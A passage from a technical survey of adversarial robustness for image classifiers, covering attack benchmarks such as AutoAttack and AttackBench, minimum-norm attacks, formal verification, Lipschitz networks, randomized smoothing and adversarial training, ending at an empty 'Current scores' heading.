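- Square Attack, a black-box attack that tries random changes and keeps the ones that help, using up to 5,000 queries

*Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (2019) introduced FAB, which treats the decision boundary as flat near the current image and moves towards the closest point on it. AutoAttack runs four attacks, including FAB, and counts an image as robust only if all four fail. It has no settings that the developers of a defence could choose badly.

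The attacks fail on different networks. The table shows the robust accuracy of four defended CIFAR-10 networks under each attack, at a budget of about 8/255. Each network is labelled with the name of the first researcher on its defence.

| Network | APGD, cross-entropy | APGD, targeted DLR | FAB | Square Attack | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry | 44.8% | 44.3% | 44.8% | 53.1% | 44.0% |
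| Atzmon | 79.7% | 41.2% | 40.7% | 48.0% | 40.2% |
| Chan | 2.1% | 0.5% | 58.1% | 71.4% | 0.3% |
| Xiao | 40.0% | 32.3% | 79.3% | 20.4% | 18.5% |

The three gradient-based attacks agreed closely on Mądry's network, as the 2017 conjecture would suggest. On Atzmon's network, the logits were so large that the gradient of cross-entropy was zero for almost every pixel value. Using only that loss would have nearly doubled the reported robust accuracy. On Xiao's network, FAB found no errors beyond those on unaltered images, and the only attack that ignores gradients did best, which is a warning sign of gradient masking.

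Different attacks can also succeed on different images. Square Attack alone reduced the accuracy of Xiao's network to 20.4%, and adding the other three attacks lowered it to 18.5%, although each of those three was much weaker overall.

Croce and Hein tested 49 networks that make no random choices. AutoAttack gave a lower robust accuracy than the original papers for all but one, and for 13 the difference was more than ten points. For the exception, its result was within 0.03 points of an evaluation that took far more computation, restarting PGD 180 times. For defences that do make random choices, they averaged APGD's gradient over 20 runs and left out FAB, because its perturbed inputs end so close to the decision boundary that a small random change can undo the error.

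*RobustBench* (2020) made AutoAttack the basis of a public leaderboard, which ranks networks by their accuracy at fixed perturbation budgets, such as 8/255 in L∞ and 0.5 in L2 for CIFAR-10. According to *VanillaBench* (2026), RobustBench is the most widely used standardized benchmark of adversarial robustness, and *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) describes AutoAttack as the benchmark's standard tool still. A shared protocol makes results comparable, but Croce and Hein proposed AutoAttack only as a minimum test for new defences. For example, the "ensemble everything everywhere" defence passed this test but failed against attacks tuned to that defence.

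### Changing the radius during the search

Minimum-norm attacks have become much faster too. When Rony ran the Carlini-Wagner attack on MNIST, the best value of c ranged from about 0.0005 for some images to 32 for others, so the attack really did need its long search. Rony's alternative, called decoupled direction and norm (DDN), has no c. It keeps the perturbation at a set L2 length, the radius, and changes the radius at every step:

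1. Move the image a short way in the direction that raises the loss.
2. Reduce the radius by 5% if the previous image was misclassified, and increase it by 5% if not.
3. Stretch or shrink the perturbation to the new radius, keeping its direction.

In the linear example from the Carlini-Wagner attack, the boundary is 0.5 away. DDN starts with a radius of 1, which grows to 1.05 because the original image is classified correctly. The radius then shrinks at each step until it falls below 0.5 at step 16. After that, it mostly alternates between a little more and a little less than 0.5. An increase followed by a decrease leaves the radius 0.25% smaller (1.05 × 0.95 = 0.9975), so the successful perturbations keep getting shorter. Within 100 steps, the shortest is less than 0.2% longer than the distance to the boundary.

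On an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, DDN found untargeted perturbations with an average length of 0.150 after computing 100 gradients per image. The Carlini-Wagner attack needed about 36,000 gradients to reach 0.154. Attacking 1,000 images took five seconds with DDN and half an hour with Carlini-Wagner. On MNIST, DDN's perturbations after 100 steps were about 4% longer than Carlini-Wagner's.

The comparison on ImageNet is less clear. DDN's perturbations averaged 0.38 and those from Rony's version of the Carlini-Wagner attack averaged 0.47, but Carlini and Wagner had reported 0.32 for the same type of network. Some of DDN's apparent advantage may come from how Rony ran the older attack. But for random targets, Rony compared DDN with Carlini and Wagner's published figure, and DDN with 1,000 steps did better, at 0.84 against 0.96.

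DDN works only in L2. Pintor, Brendel and colleagues (2021), in *Fast Minimum-norm Adversarial Attacks through Adaptive Norm Constraints*, extended the idea to L0, L1 and L∞ with an attack called FMN. Until it finds its first error, FMN estimates the distance to the boundary by treating the network as linear:

new radius = current size of the perturbation + logit margin / size of the margin's gradient

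In the linear example, the margin is 2 and falls by 4 per unit of distance, so the first estimate is 2/4 = 0.5, which is exact. Once FMN has found an error, it shrinks the radius after each success and enlarges it after each failure, as DDN does, but by smaller and smaller percentages. It also lets the perturbation be shorter than the radius, while DDN always stretches it to the full radius. Pintor and colleagues found that this stretching hinders the search in other norms, especially those that favour changing few pixels.

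FMN's largest advantage was in L1. On one adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, its median perturbation size was 3.04, compared with 3.75 for the best competing attack. FMN often came within 10% of its final result in fewer than 100 steps. In L2 and L∞ it was about as good as the best existing attacks, and it did slightly worse than some of them on robust MNIST networks. Pintor and colleagues suspect that noisy gradients and flat regions around the images slowed its first steps. *HO-FMN* (2024) added an automatic search for better settings.

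### Comparing attacks on equal terms

Papers that introduce an attack usually report that it beats earlier ones, but they use different networks, software and numbers of steps. *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) compared 102 implementations of 20 attacks under the same conditions, on five CIFAR-10 and four ImageNet networks. Each attack could make at most 2,000 passes through the network per image. An ordinary step uses one forward pass to compute the logits and one backward pass to compute a gradient, so this limit allows about 1,000 steps. Fixed-budget attacks had to split these passes across ten runs at different perturbation budgets, to narrow down the smallest budget at which they succeeded.

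The score, called optimality, compares an attack with the best result that any of the attacks found for each image. Let A be the clean accuracy and ε₀ the budget at which these best results reduce accuracy to zero. Then

optimality = (A · ε₀ − area under the attack's robustness curve) / (A · ε₀ − area under the best curve)

For the five test images from the start of the report, suppose the best results match the true distances of 0, 0.1, 0.3, 0.6 and 1.2, while one attack finds errors at 0, 0.1, 0.4, 0.9 and 1.2. The clean accuracy is 0.8 and ε₀ is 1.2, so A · ε₀ is 0.96. The areas are the average distances, 0.52 for the attack and 0.44 for the best results. The attack's optimality is (0.96 − 0.52)/(0.96 − 0.44) = 0.44/0.52, or about 85%.

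No attack scored 100% in any norm. On CIFAR-10, the best scores were 98.4% in L0 for σ-zero, 93.2% in L1 for PDPGD, 92.9% in L2 for DDN, and 97.6% in L∞ for the targeted version of APGD. Nearly all the leading attacks set the step size independently of the gradient's size, and the top scorer in each norm changed its step size during the search.

The choice of software sometimes mattered more than the choice of attack. In L1 on CIFAR-10, APGD scored 90.9% in its original version but about 26% in the ART library. ART's version made five random starts by default instead of one, which used up the passes before the attack could try smaller budgets. In L∞ on ImageNet, the original version scored only 39.1%, while the version in the AdvLib library, which used the DLR loss instead of cross-entropy by default, scored 97%. A well-known attack run with its default settings may therefore be very weak.

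The L∞ Carlini-Wagner attack was among the five worst on CIFAR-10, with 62.5%. Most versions normally take 10,000 steps for each value of c, but Cinà and colleagues limited the whole search to 2,000 passes. Some versions also made two backward passes per step when one would have been enough. The attack is therefore a poor choice when computation is limited, but the result is little evidence of how strong it is when it has enough time.

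### Building ensembles under a budget

Since no single attack was best everywhere, Scionis and colleagues looked for the best way to divide a limited number of passes among several attacks. They started with seven minimum-norm attacks, including DDN, FMN and a new version of APGD that changes its radius much as FMN does. Most could restart from random points, and all could target particular wrong classes.

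They built each ensemble step by step, starting with no attacks. At each step, they made the addition that gave the largest increase in average optimality across 17 networks per extra pass. They stopped when they had used 4,000, 8,000 or 12,000 passes per image. The best mixture depended on the norm. In the largest L∞ ensemble, the new version of APGD used 7,500 of the 12,000 passes and FMN used 1,000.

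Scionis and colleagues then compared the ensembles with AutoAttack on 13 other networks. The table shows the results for 12,000 passes, first for optimality over the whole robustness curve and then for robust accuracy at AutoAttack's usual budgets.

| Norm | Ensemble at least equal over the whole curve | Ensemble at least equal at the usual budget | Average robust accuracy compared with AutoAttack |
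|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | 13 of 13 | 10 of 13 | 0.6 points lower |
| L2 | 12 of 13 | 13 of 13 | 1.5 points lower |
| L∞ | 10 of 13 | 5 of 13 | 0.2 points higher |

The ensembles are clearly stronger than AutoAttack in L2. On one ImageNet network, robust accuracy was 20.3% under AutoAttack and 15.5% under the ensemble. In L∞, the norm researchers have studied most, AutoAttack is still slightly better at its usual budget.

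The comparison over whole curves may slightly favor the ensembles. Each AutoAttack run gives only one point on the curve, so Scionis and colleagues ran it at ten budgets per network and joined the points with straight lines. Where the true curve dips below these lines, AutoAttack looks weaker than it is. However, AutoAttack needed up to about 7,000 passes per image for a single budget, while 12,000 passes gave the ensemble's whole curve.

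A short run is sometimes enough to compare two networks, because further passes can only lower a network's estimated curve. In one L∞ comparison, one network's curve after 4,000 passes was already entirely below another's after 12,000, so completing the first network's evaluation could only have widened the difference.

### When robustness curves cross

Ranking networks on a leaderboard at one budget means assuming their order would be much the same at other budgets. Scionis and colleagues tested this assumption on 20 CIFAR-10 and 10 ImageNet networks. As the L2 budget changed, 17 of the CIFAR-10 networks moved by at least five places. As the L∞ budget changed, all ten ImageNet networks moved by at least two places.

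In one example, a CIFAR-10 network trained only against L∞ perturbations had a robust accuracy of 71.1% at the usual L2 budget of 0.5, compared with 58.9% for a network trained against L1, L2 and L∞ perturbations together. The first network's accuracy fell faster as the budget grew, so the order reversed at larger budgets. Which network ranks as more robust therefore depends on the budget, and no property of the networks makes the leaderboard's value of 0.5 the right one.

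Some changes in rank are unimportant. Each test used 1,000 images, so a robust accuracy near 50% has a standard error of about 1.6 points, and networks with similar scores can change order by chance. At very small budgets, the ranking mostly reflects clean accuracy.

To avoid choosing a budget, Scionis and colleagues rank networks by the area under the whole curve. They divide this area by that of a hypothetical network whose distance for each image is the largest found for any real network. On this measure, the network trained against three norms scores 60.4% in L2 and the other scores 59.5%, although the other was 12 points ahead at one budget.

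But dividing every network's area by the same number doesn't change the ranking, so the networks are still ranked by average distance, which a few images with very distant errors can raise. The ranking also depends on the norm. The network that came first in L∞ on CIFAR-10 was in the bottom half in L0, L1 and L2. Scionis and colleagues recommend looking at the curves as well as the area.

### Errors that every attack misses

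Optimality measures how close an attack comes to the smallest perturbation found by any attack in the comparison, which may not be the smallest that exists. If the nearest misclassified input is 0.3 away and every attack stops at 0.4, they all get a perfect score for that image. The ensembles' average L∞ score of 99.6% means that they do almost as well as the full set of attacks they came from, but their distances could still be more than 0.4% above the true minimum.

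Adding attacks helps less if they resemble each other. Pintor and colleagues note that most attacks are small variations on one technique and tend to fail together. Scionis and colleagues used only attacks that follow gradients, and acknowledge that their method does not reliably test defences that obscure gradients. The best gradient-based attack in AutoAttack left Xiao's network with 32.3% accuracy, but random search reduced it to 20.4%, so using only the gradient-based attacks would have overstated the network's robust accuracy by at least 11.9 percentage points.

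Exact calculations on very small networks have found misclassified inputs closer to the original than those found by attacks. Nobody can do these calculations for the networks in AttackBench or RobustBench, so an image may still have a misclassified version within the perturbation budget even if every attack tried on it fails.

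## Proofs that no error lies nearby

A certificate proves that the classifier makes no error on any image within a stated distance of the original, whereas a failed attack shows only that it made none on the images the attack tried.

*Proving Neural Network Robustness* is a tutorial for Vehicle, a language in which programmers write robustness claims. The tutorial turns the claim about one MNIST image into nine questions, one for each wrong digit, for a program called a verifier. For each wrong digit, the verifier checks whether any valid image within the allowed amount of change can score that digit at least as high as the correct one.

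A verifier can find a proof, find a counterexample, or stop without an answer. Given enough time, a complete verifier always finds a proof or a counterexample, but an incomplete one may stop without an answer even when the image is robust.

Brau, Piras and colleagues point out in *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026) that a certificate shows that a prediction is stable, not that it is correct. If a network mistakes a cat for a dog, a certificate guarantees only that the network makes the same mistake on every nearby image. Certified accuracy is therefore the share of test images that the network labels correctly and that have a certificate at the chosen budget.

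### Interval bound propagation

The simplest way to look for a proof is to compute the lowest and highest value that each number in the network can take, layer by layer. Consider a network with two inputs, two hidden units and one score:

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂)

h₂ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂)

score = h₁ + h₂ − 1.7

A positive score means the network classifies the input correctly. At the input (1, 0) both hidden units equal 1, so the score is 0.3. The table shows what happens with an L∞ budget of 0.1.

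| Quantity | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 0.9 | 1.1 |
| x₂ | −0.1 | 0.1 |
| h₁ | 0.8 | 1.2 |
| h₂ | 0.8 | 1.2 |
| Score, from the intervals | −0.1 | 0.7 |
| Score, true range | 0.1 | 0.5 |

There is no error within the budget, but the intervals don't prove this because they allow a negative score. The first hidden unit falls to 0.8 only when x₂ is 0.1, and the second only when x₂ is −0.1. x₂ cannot take both values at once, but the method treats the two units as if they varied independently. When the units are combined, x₂ cancels out, and the score is 2x₁ − 1.7 everywhere within the budget.

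For a small budget ε, the true lowest score is 0.3 − 2ε, but the intervals give a lower bound of 0.3 − 4ε. The intervals can therefore certify this input only up to a distance of 0.075, half the true minimum distance of 0.15.

The slack grows with every layer, so in a deep network trained the ordinary way, the final intervals are usually too wide to prove anything. In *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018) trained networks to lower the worst loss that the intervals allow, which made the intervals tight.

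### Tighter bounds and branch-and-bound

We can tighten the bounds by carrying formulas through the network instead of intervals. In the example, both hidden units always receive positive inputs, so they equal x₁ − x₂ and x₁ + x₂ exactly. Adding them and subtracting 1.7 gives 2x₁ − 1.7, which is at least 0.1, so the proof succeeds.

It gets harder when the input z to a ReLU can have either sign, because the function bends at zero and no single linear formula describes it. If z lies between −1 and 1, the verifier can enclose the function between two straight lines:

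αz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ (z + 1)/2, for any slope α from 0 to 1

At z = 0 the true output is 0, but the upper line allows 0.5. In a network with thousands of such units, this slack can add up until the bounds are too loose to prove robustness.

Branch-and-bound removes the slack in the bounds by splitting the problem according to whether the input z to a ReLU unit is positive or negative. The unit's output is z in the first case and 0 in the second, so the formula for it is exact within each case. The verifier computes bounds for each case, sets aside the cases it has proved, and splits the rest on another unit.

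A verifier can also split the input. In the small network, cutting the range of x₂ in half raises the lowest score from −0.1 to 0, and cutting it into quarters raises it to 0.05, which completes the proof. Splitting the input suits networks with few inputs. Halving the range of every value in a CIFAR-10 image would create 2³⁰⁷² pieces, so for images verifiers usually split on hidden units.

Fifty ReLU units whose inputs could be either positive or negative can produce 2⁵⁰ cases, or about 10¹⁵. In practice, tight bounds usually let the verifier skip most of them. Brau and colleagues cite a proof that complete verification of ReLU networks is NP-complete, so every known method can take exponentially long in the worst case.

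### The 2026 verification competition

Developers compare their verifiers every year at VNN-COMP, on cloud machines of equal cost. Eight teams took part in 2025, according to Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that 11 teams took part with 13 tools in July 2026. The main track had 3,373 problems, ranging from image classification to collision avoidance for aircraft.

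The winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of them, or 94%, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. It runs on a GPU and combines branch-and-bound with linear bounds that it tightens by gradient ascent. Vibecheck came second with 3,108. Its developers built it in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code.

The results of SuperSimple, an intentionally simple entry, show that finding proofs is harder than finding counterexamples. SuperSimple runs PGD to look for counterexamples and then tries linear bounds without any splitting. It found 1,007 counterexamples, not far behind the winner, but only 544 proofs. Part of the difference may be because SuperSimple is listed for 17 sets of problems and α,β-CROWN for 24.

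The largest network in the competition was VGG-16, an ImageNet classifier with 138 million parameters. It appeared in only 18 problems, some of which allowed just one pixel to change. The CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet classifiers had between 2.5 and 3.8 million parameters. The two vision transformers had fewer than 80,000 and labelled only about 60% of CIFAR-10 images correctly, yet their problems were meant to be hard even at a budget of 1/255. The number of parameters is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. The 94% of problems settled is also not the share of images on which the networks were robust, because many of the answers were counterexamples, and the α,β-CROWN team, which proposed the vision transformer, CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet problems, had left out the images that were easiest to certify.

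Verifiers can have bugs too. Eight of the competition's 13 tools gave at least one incorrect answer or failed to supply a valid counterexample. The winner had one such failure, and a tool called Agate had 955, partly because of a last-minute bug. Ladner and colleagues hope the competition will eventually require proofs that a separate program can check.

*No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) argues that verifiers prove claims about a network with exact arithmetic, while a computer rounds every result, and the rounding depends on the number format and the order of the operations. A proof with a very small margin may therefore not hold for the deployed network.

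### Certified and attacked accuracy

Attacking and certifying the same network at the same budget is the best way to see how much the proofs miss. Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026) did this with AutoAttack and α,β-CROWN in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*. They trained a seven-layer network adversarially, then trained a second one of the same design on a mixture of interval bounds and the first network's outputs.

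| Images and L∞ budget | Training | Clean | Under AutoAttack | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Adversarial | 88.7% | 72.4% | about 0% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | With interval bounds | 79.2% | 68.4% | 65.1% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Adversarial | 73.6% | 42.0% | about 0% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | With interval bounds | 53.7% | 36.7% | 35.8% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Adversarial | 46.8% | 33.2% | about 0% |
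| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | With interval bounds | 40.1% | 31.1% | 28.2% |

For the second CIFAR-10 network at 8/255, the true robust accuracy is between 35.8% and 36.7%, but for the adversarially trained one it could be anywhere up to 42.0%. The zeros mean that the verifier ran out of time, not that it found errors. It was tested on only ten images per network and could certify none of them within 1,000 seconds. If it could certify one image in four, it would still fail on all ten about 6% of the time.

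The interval bounds need little weight in training. On TinyImageNet, Melis and colleagues tried weights from 5% down to 0.05%. Lowering the weight raised accuracy on both clean and attacked inputs across this range. Certified accuracy also rose at first, but fell sharply once the bounds became too loose for the verifier.

A network with higher certified accuracy is not always more robust. In another comparison at 2/255, the new method had a certified accuracy of 65.2% and an attacked accuracy of 68.4%, while an earlier method, CC-DIST, had 59.8% and 70.0%. Each network's true robust accuracy lies between its two figures. These ranges overlap, so we know which network is easier to certify but not which is more robust.

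More computing time would narrow the ranges, but slowly. Ladner and colleagues describe six networks trained for certification, each tested on 10,000 images with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. α,β-CROWN timed out on 2,994 of the 60,000 problems, or about 35 days of computing without an answer. For one wide CIFAR-10 network at 2/255, it certified 60.3% of the images and timed out on another 14.3%. If it settled the rest, the network's robust accuracy is between 60.3% and 74.6%.

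The highest certified accuracy that Melis and colleagues list for CIFAR-10 at a perturbation size of 8/255 is 40.4%, still below the 44.0% that Mądry's adversarially trained network from 2017 kept under AutoAttack at about the same size. SortNet, which limits how far each layer can stretch distances, achieved the 40.4%. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026) also describes methods of this kind as the clear leaders at this perturbation size.

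### Networks that cannot stretch distances

The Lipschitz bound divides the logit margin by the network's steepest slope, and for ordinary networks it is usually too small to be useful. Developers can instead build a network from layers that never increase the distance between two inputs. The list of logits then moves no further than the image does, and every prediction comes with an L2 certificate:

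certified distance = logit margin / √2

If a network never increases the Euclidean distance between two inputs, a margin of 2 between its top two class scores proves that no change to the input smaller than 1.41 can alter the classification. Checking this takes one run of the network and no search. Multiplying together the limits on how much each layer can stretch distances usually gives a loose bound for the whole network, but the bound stays fairly tight if most layers preserve distances exactly, as rotations do.

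In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) scaled this approach up to two billion parameters. Their layers rotate the features at each position and shift some of them to neighbouring positions. Hu and colleagues could not use the attention layers of ordinary transformers because those can stretch distances without limit, as Brau and colleagues explain.

On CIFAR-10, their best network had 512 million parameters and a clean accuracy of 92.7%. Its certified accuracy was 81.7% at an L2 budget of 0.14, 68.6% at 0.28 and 55.8% at 0.42. For comparison, one of the networks that Scionis and colleagues attacked kept 71.1% accuracy at the larger budget of 0.5.

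ImageNet is much harder. The two-billion-parameter version had a certified accuracy of 41.2% at a budget of 0.14, and a second one, trained for larger perturbations, had 22.4% at a budget of 1. Size alone seems to bring modest gains, since an earlier network with 86 million parameters had already reached 40.7% at 0.14, although it was also trained on extra computer-generated images.

### Randomized smoothing

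Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, build a smoothed classifier from any existing classifier, called the base classifier, without analysing the network. To label an image, the smoothed classifier makes many copies of it, adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to each, runs the base classifier on them and returns the most common label.

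Suppose that the base classifier gives this label to a noisy copy with a probability of at least p, where p is above ½. The smoothed classifier then returns the same label everywhere within an L2 distance of

R = σ Φ⁻¹(p)

With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, the radius is 0.5 × 2.33 = 1.16.

The proof considers what happens to the vote when the image moves. The noisy copies move with it, but the old and new clouds of copies overlap, so the vote can change only gradually. Of all base classifiers with the same p, the one whose vote falls fastest has a flat boundary at right angles to the movement. After a move of length s, its vote is

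Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − s/σ)

In the example, the half-space classifier's share of the vote falls from 0.99 to 0.91 after a move of 0.5, to 0.63 after a move of 1, and to ½ at 1.16. Any other base classifier that starts at 0.99 keeps at least as large a share after the same move. The half-space formula therefore guarantees that the smoothed classifier's prediction won't change within a distance of 1.16, whatever the boundary's shape. For an ordinary classifier, the formula gives the distance to the boundary only if the boundary is flat.

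The guarantee covers only the smoothed classifier, so users have to run it for every prediction. The base classifier may still misclassify an image right next to the original. Cohen and colleagues took 0.15 seconds to classify each ImageNet picture using 100 noisy copies, but the vote was too close to call for 12% of the pictures. An attacker who stays within the certified radius cannot change the winning label, but may be able to bring the vote so close to a tie that the classifier often gives no answer.

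Nobody can compute p exactly for a neural network, so Cohen and colleagues estimate it. They use 100 noisy copies to guess the most common label and another 100,000 to calculate a lower bound on its probability. The chance of a false certificate is at most 0.1% per image, or an average of up to ten false certificates over 10,000 images.

The number of copies also limits the radius. Even if all n copies get the same label, the lower bound on p is only 0.001^(1/n). The table shows the largest possible radius for σ = 0.5.

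| Noisy copies, all with the same label | Lower bound on p | Largest radius |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.933 | 0.75 |
| 1,000 | 0.9931 | 1.23 |
| 10,000 | 0.99931 | 1.60 |
| 100,000 | 0.999931 | 1.91 |

This limit makes published results drop suddenly as the radius grows. In *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025), one method with σ = 0.25 certified 96.9% of MNIST images at a radius of 0.75 and none at 1.00. At that noise level, the certified radius is only 0.95 even when 100,000 noisy copies of an image all get the same label.

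More noise raises the limit on the certified radius but makes the images harder to recognise. On ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues certified 49% of images at a radius of 0.5 with σ = 0.25, and 12% at a radius of 3 with σ = 1. Raising σ from 0.25 to 1 reduced clean accuracy from 67% to 44%. At a radius of 1 they certified 37%, more than the 22.4% that Hu and colleagues reached in 2026. But each certificate took 110 seconds on 2019 hardware and has a small chance of being false, while a Lipschitz certificate needs only one run of the network and no sampling.

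Newer versions first remove most of the noise with a diffusion model, so they can use a classifier that was never trained on noisy images. *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025), for example, uses such a classifier with 88.6% accuracy on clean ImageNet images. The extra model makes certification slower. *Certified Robustness from Approximate Gaussian Mixture Structures in Pretrained Latent Spaces* (2026) introduces a method that is 9 to 12 times faster than the diffusion-based ones but certifies fewer ImageNet images.

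## Adversarial training and what robustness costs in accuracy

Adversarial training produces the networks with the highest accuracy under attack. At each training step, an attack computes new perturbed images, and the network trains on them. Verifiers can rarely certify these networks, so nearly all the evidence that they are robust comes from testing them with attacks. Adversarially trained networks also tend to label clean images less accurately than ordinary networks.

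### The min-max objective

Ordinary training looks for weights θ that make the average loss L on the training images small. Mądry and colleagues replaced the loss at each image with the highest loss anywhere in the ball around it:

minimise over θ the average of [ max L(θ, x + δ, y) over all δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε ]

The inner maximum describes an attack on the current network, and the outer minimum describes training. Nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly for a large network, so PGD approximates it. One training step goes as follows:

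1. Take a batch of training images, start from a random perturbation of each, and run PGD with the weights fixed. A common recipe for CIFAR-10 takes ten steps of 2/255 within an L∞ budget of 8/255.
2. Run the network on the perturbed images and compute the loss against the original labels.
3. Compute the gradient of this loss with respect to the weights, holding the perturbed images fixed, and update the weights.

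Each training step changes the network's weights, and therefore its errors, so the attack has to start again for the next batch. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) estimates that a ten-step attack makes each training step take nine times as much computation.

The linear classifier with weights of ±0.1 shows how the objective changes what a network learns. For an image with a score of 5, the ordinary loss is only 0.007. The worst perturbation within 8/255 lowers the score to −4.6 and raises the loss to 4.6. Multiplying the weights and bias by ten lowers the ordinary loss to almost zero but raises the worst-case loss to 46. Because scaling up the logits makes the worst-case loss on this image larger, adversarial training has to find a different pattern of weights, one that gives a larger margin relative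 to the change an attacker can cause.

Mądry and colleagues found that labelling images correctly under attack takes a much larger network than labelling clean images does. A robust boundary has to avoid the whole box of allowed changes around each training image, so it may need to be more complicated than one that only separates the images themselves. Their CIFAR-10 network labelled 87% of clean images correctly and 46% under the strongest attacks they tried. On MNIST, their best network labelled more than 89% correctly under attack.

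The attack used in training also has to be strong enough. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) reports that networks trained on CIFAR-10 with the single-step fast gradient sign method reached a robust accuracy of 74.7% at a budget of 2/255. At 12/255, robust accuracy was 0%, although clean accuracy was still 80.2%. The network had probably learned to make the single step miss, which is a form of gradient masking. The paper's own single-step method avoided the collapse and reached a robust accuracy of 32.1% at 12/255, with a clean accuracy of 71.1%.

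### Separate prices for clean and robust error

An image counts as an error in a robustness test either because the classifier gets the clean image wrong or because it gets the clean image right but has an error within the budget. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, call the second kind boundary error, so that

robust error = clean error + boundary error

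The five test images have minimum distances of 0, 0.1, 0.3, 0.6 and 1.2, so the robust error at a budget of 0.25 is 2/5. Of this, 1/5 is clean error from the first image and 1/5 is boundary error from the second.

The min-max objective combines the two. Zhang and colleagues' method, TRADES, gives each its own term. If p(x) is the network's list of probabilities for image x, the version for many classes is

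minimise the average of [ L(p(x), y) + β · max D(p(x), p(x + δ)) ]

The first term is the ordinary loss on the clean image. In the second, D measures how much the predicted probabilities change, and the attack searches for the permitted perturbation that changes them most. This term doesn't use the correct label and only penalises changes in the predicted probabilities near x. β sets how heavily those changes are penalised.

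Zhang and colleagues illustrate the trade-off with inputs spread evenly between 0 and 1, where the correct label alternates between two classes in intervals of width ε. A perfect classifier has 0% clean error but 100% robust error, because every point is within ε of an interval with the other label. A classifier that always gives the same answer has 50% error on both measures. Raising β from very small to very large changes the preferred classifier from the perfect one to the constant one.

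On CIFAR-10, Zhang and colleagues reported a robust accuracy of about 57% at a budget of 0.031. RobustBench now lists their network at 53.1% robust accuracy and 84.9% clean accuracy. Its robust accuracy is still nine points higher than that of Mądry's network, and its clean accuracy is about two points lower.

In more recent training runs, giving robustness more weight has not always increased it. Wu, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, trained the same vision transformer with different values of β, which sets that weight. Raising β from 2 to 6 lowered clean accuracy from 95.2% to 93.1%, while robust accuracy stayed between 70.7% and 71.3%. With 10,000 test images, the differences in robust accuracy could be due to chance.

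### Model size, generated data and compute

CIFAR-10 has only 50,000 training images, too few for adversarial training, so developers now add millions of images generated by diffusion models. RobustBench lists several versions of one large network, WideResNet-70-16, trained with different extra data. Their training methods also differed somewhat, so not all of the improvement comes from the extra data.

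| Images added to the training set | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy at 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.3% | 57.1% |
| Extra images, not generated | 91.1% | 65.9% |
| 100 million generated images, 2021 | 88.7% | 66.1% |
| 50 million generated images, 2023 | 93.3% | 70.7% |

The 2023 images came from better diffusion models, and training on half as many of them produced a more robust network. Robust accuracy also rises with network size. With the same 100 million images from 2021, it was 58.5% for a small ResNet, 63.4% for a medium-sized one and 66.1% for the large one.

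Vision transformers depend even more on generated images. When Wu and colleagues trained one on the original CIFAR-10 images alone, it labelled 77.2% of clean images correctly and 56.9% under a 40-step PGD attack. When 90% of the training images were generated, the figures were 94.4% and 73.8%. Training on generated images alone gave almost the same results.

Bartoldson and colleagues measured how the returns diminish. They trained networks with 6 million to 316 million weights on 5 million to 100 million generated images of varying quality, and fitted the formula

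loss = A/Nᵃ + B/Dᵇ + E

where N is the number of weights and D is the number of training images. The other letters are constants, though B and E depend on the quality of the images. E is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large network and endless data. With good images, the best use of extra compute is to increase N and D at about the same rate, so ten times as much compute should go into a network about three times as large, trained on about three times as many images.

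By this measure, the best earlier network was too large for its training data. With the same compute, Bartoldson and colleagues trained a network less than a third the size on more images and raised robust accuracy from 70.7% to 71.6%. Their largest run, on 500 million images, reached 73.7% robust accuracy and 93.7% clean accuracy.

They also used the formula to predict that robust accuracy would level off near 90% even with perfect generated images, and that reaching that level would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations. Their best network took a little over 10²¹, so the prediction extrapolates by a factor of almost a billion, and it assumes the same kind of network and training. The limit may be partly due to attacked images that no longer match their labels, since people misclassify some of them too.

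Wu and colleagues achieved higher robust accuracy with a different architecture. Their smaller transformer had a robust accuracy of 71.3% after 2,000 epochs, or rounds of training, and 72.5% after 6,000. A larger transformer reached 72.2% after 2,000 epochs and 75.0% after 10,000, with a clean accuracy of 95.8% after the longer training.

The largest gains have come on ImageNet. Wang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*, trained a transformer with a billion weights on more than a billion web images. These images have captions instead of class labels, so the network learned to match each perturbed image to its caption. To reduce the compute needed, most of the training used images shrunk to 84 × 84 pixels and a weak attack with one or two steps. A much shorter second stage used full-sized images and a three-step attack. At a budget of 4/255, the final network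 had a robust accuracy of 71.0%, compared with 59.6% for the best earlier network. Training it took about 12 times as much compute.

Their smaller experiments separate the effects of model size and data. With the standard 1.3 million ImageNet images, going from a large transformer to a huge one raised accuracy under PGD by only 0.2 points. With a 13-million-image version of ImageNet, the same change added 2.2 points. Switching to the larger, more varied dataset added 1.4 points even when the number of samples processed during training stayed the same.

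### Current scores

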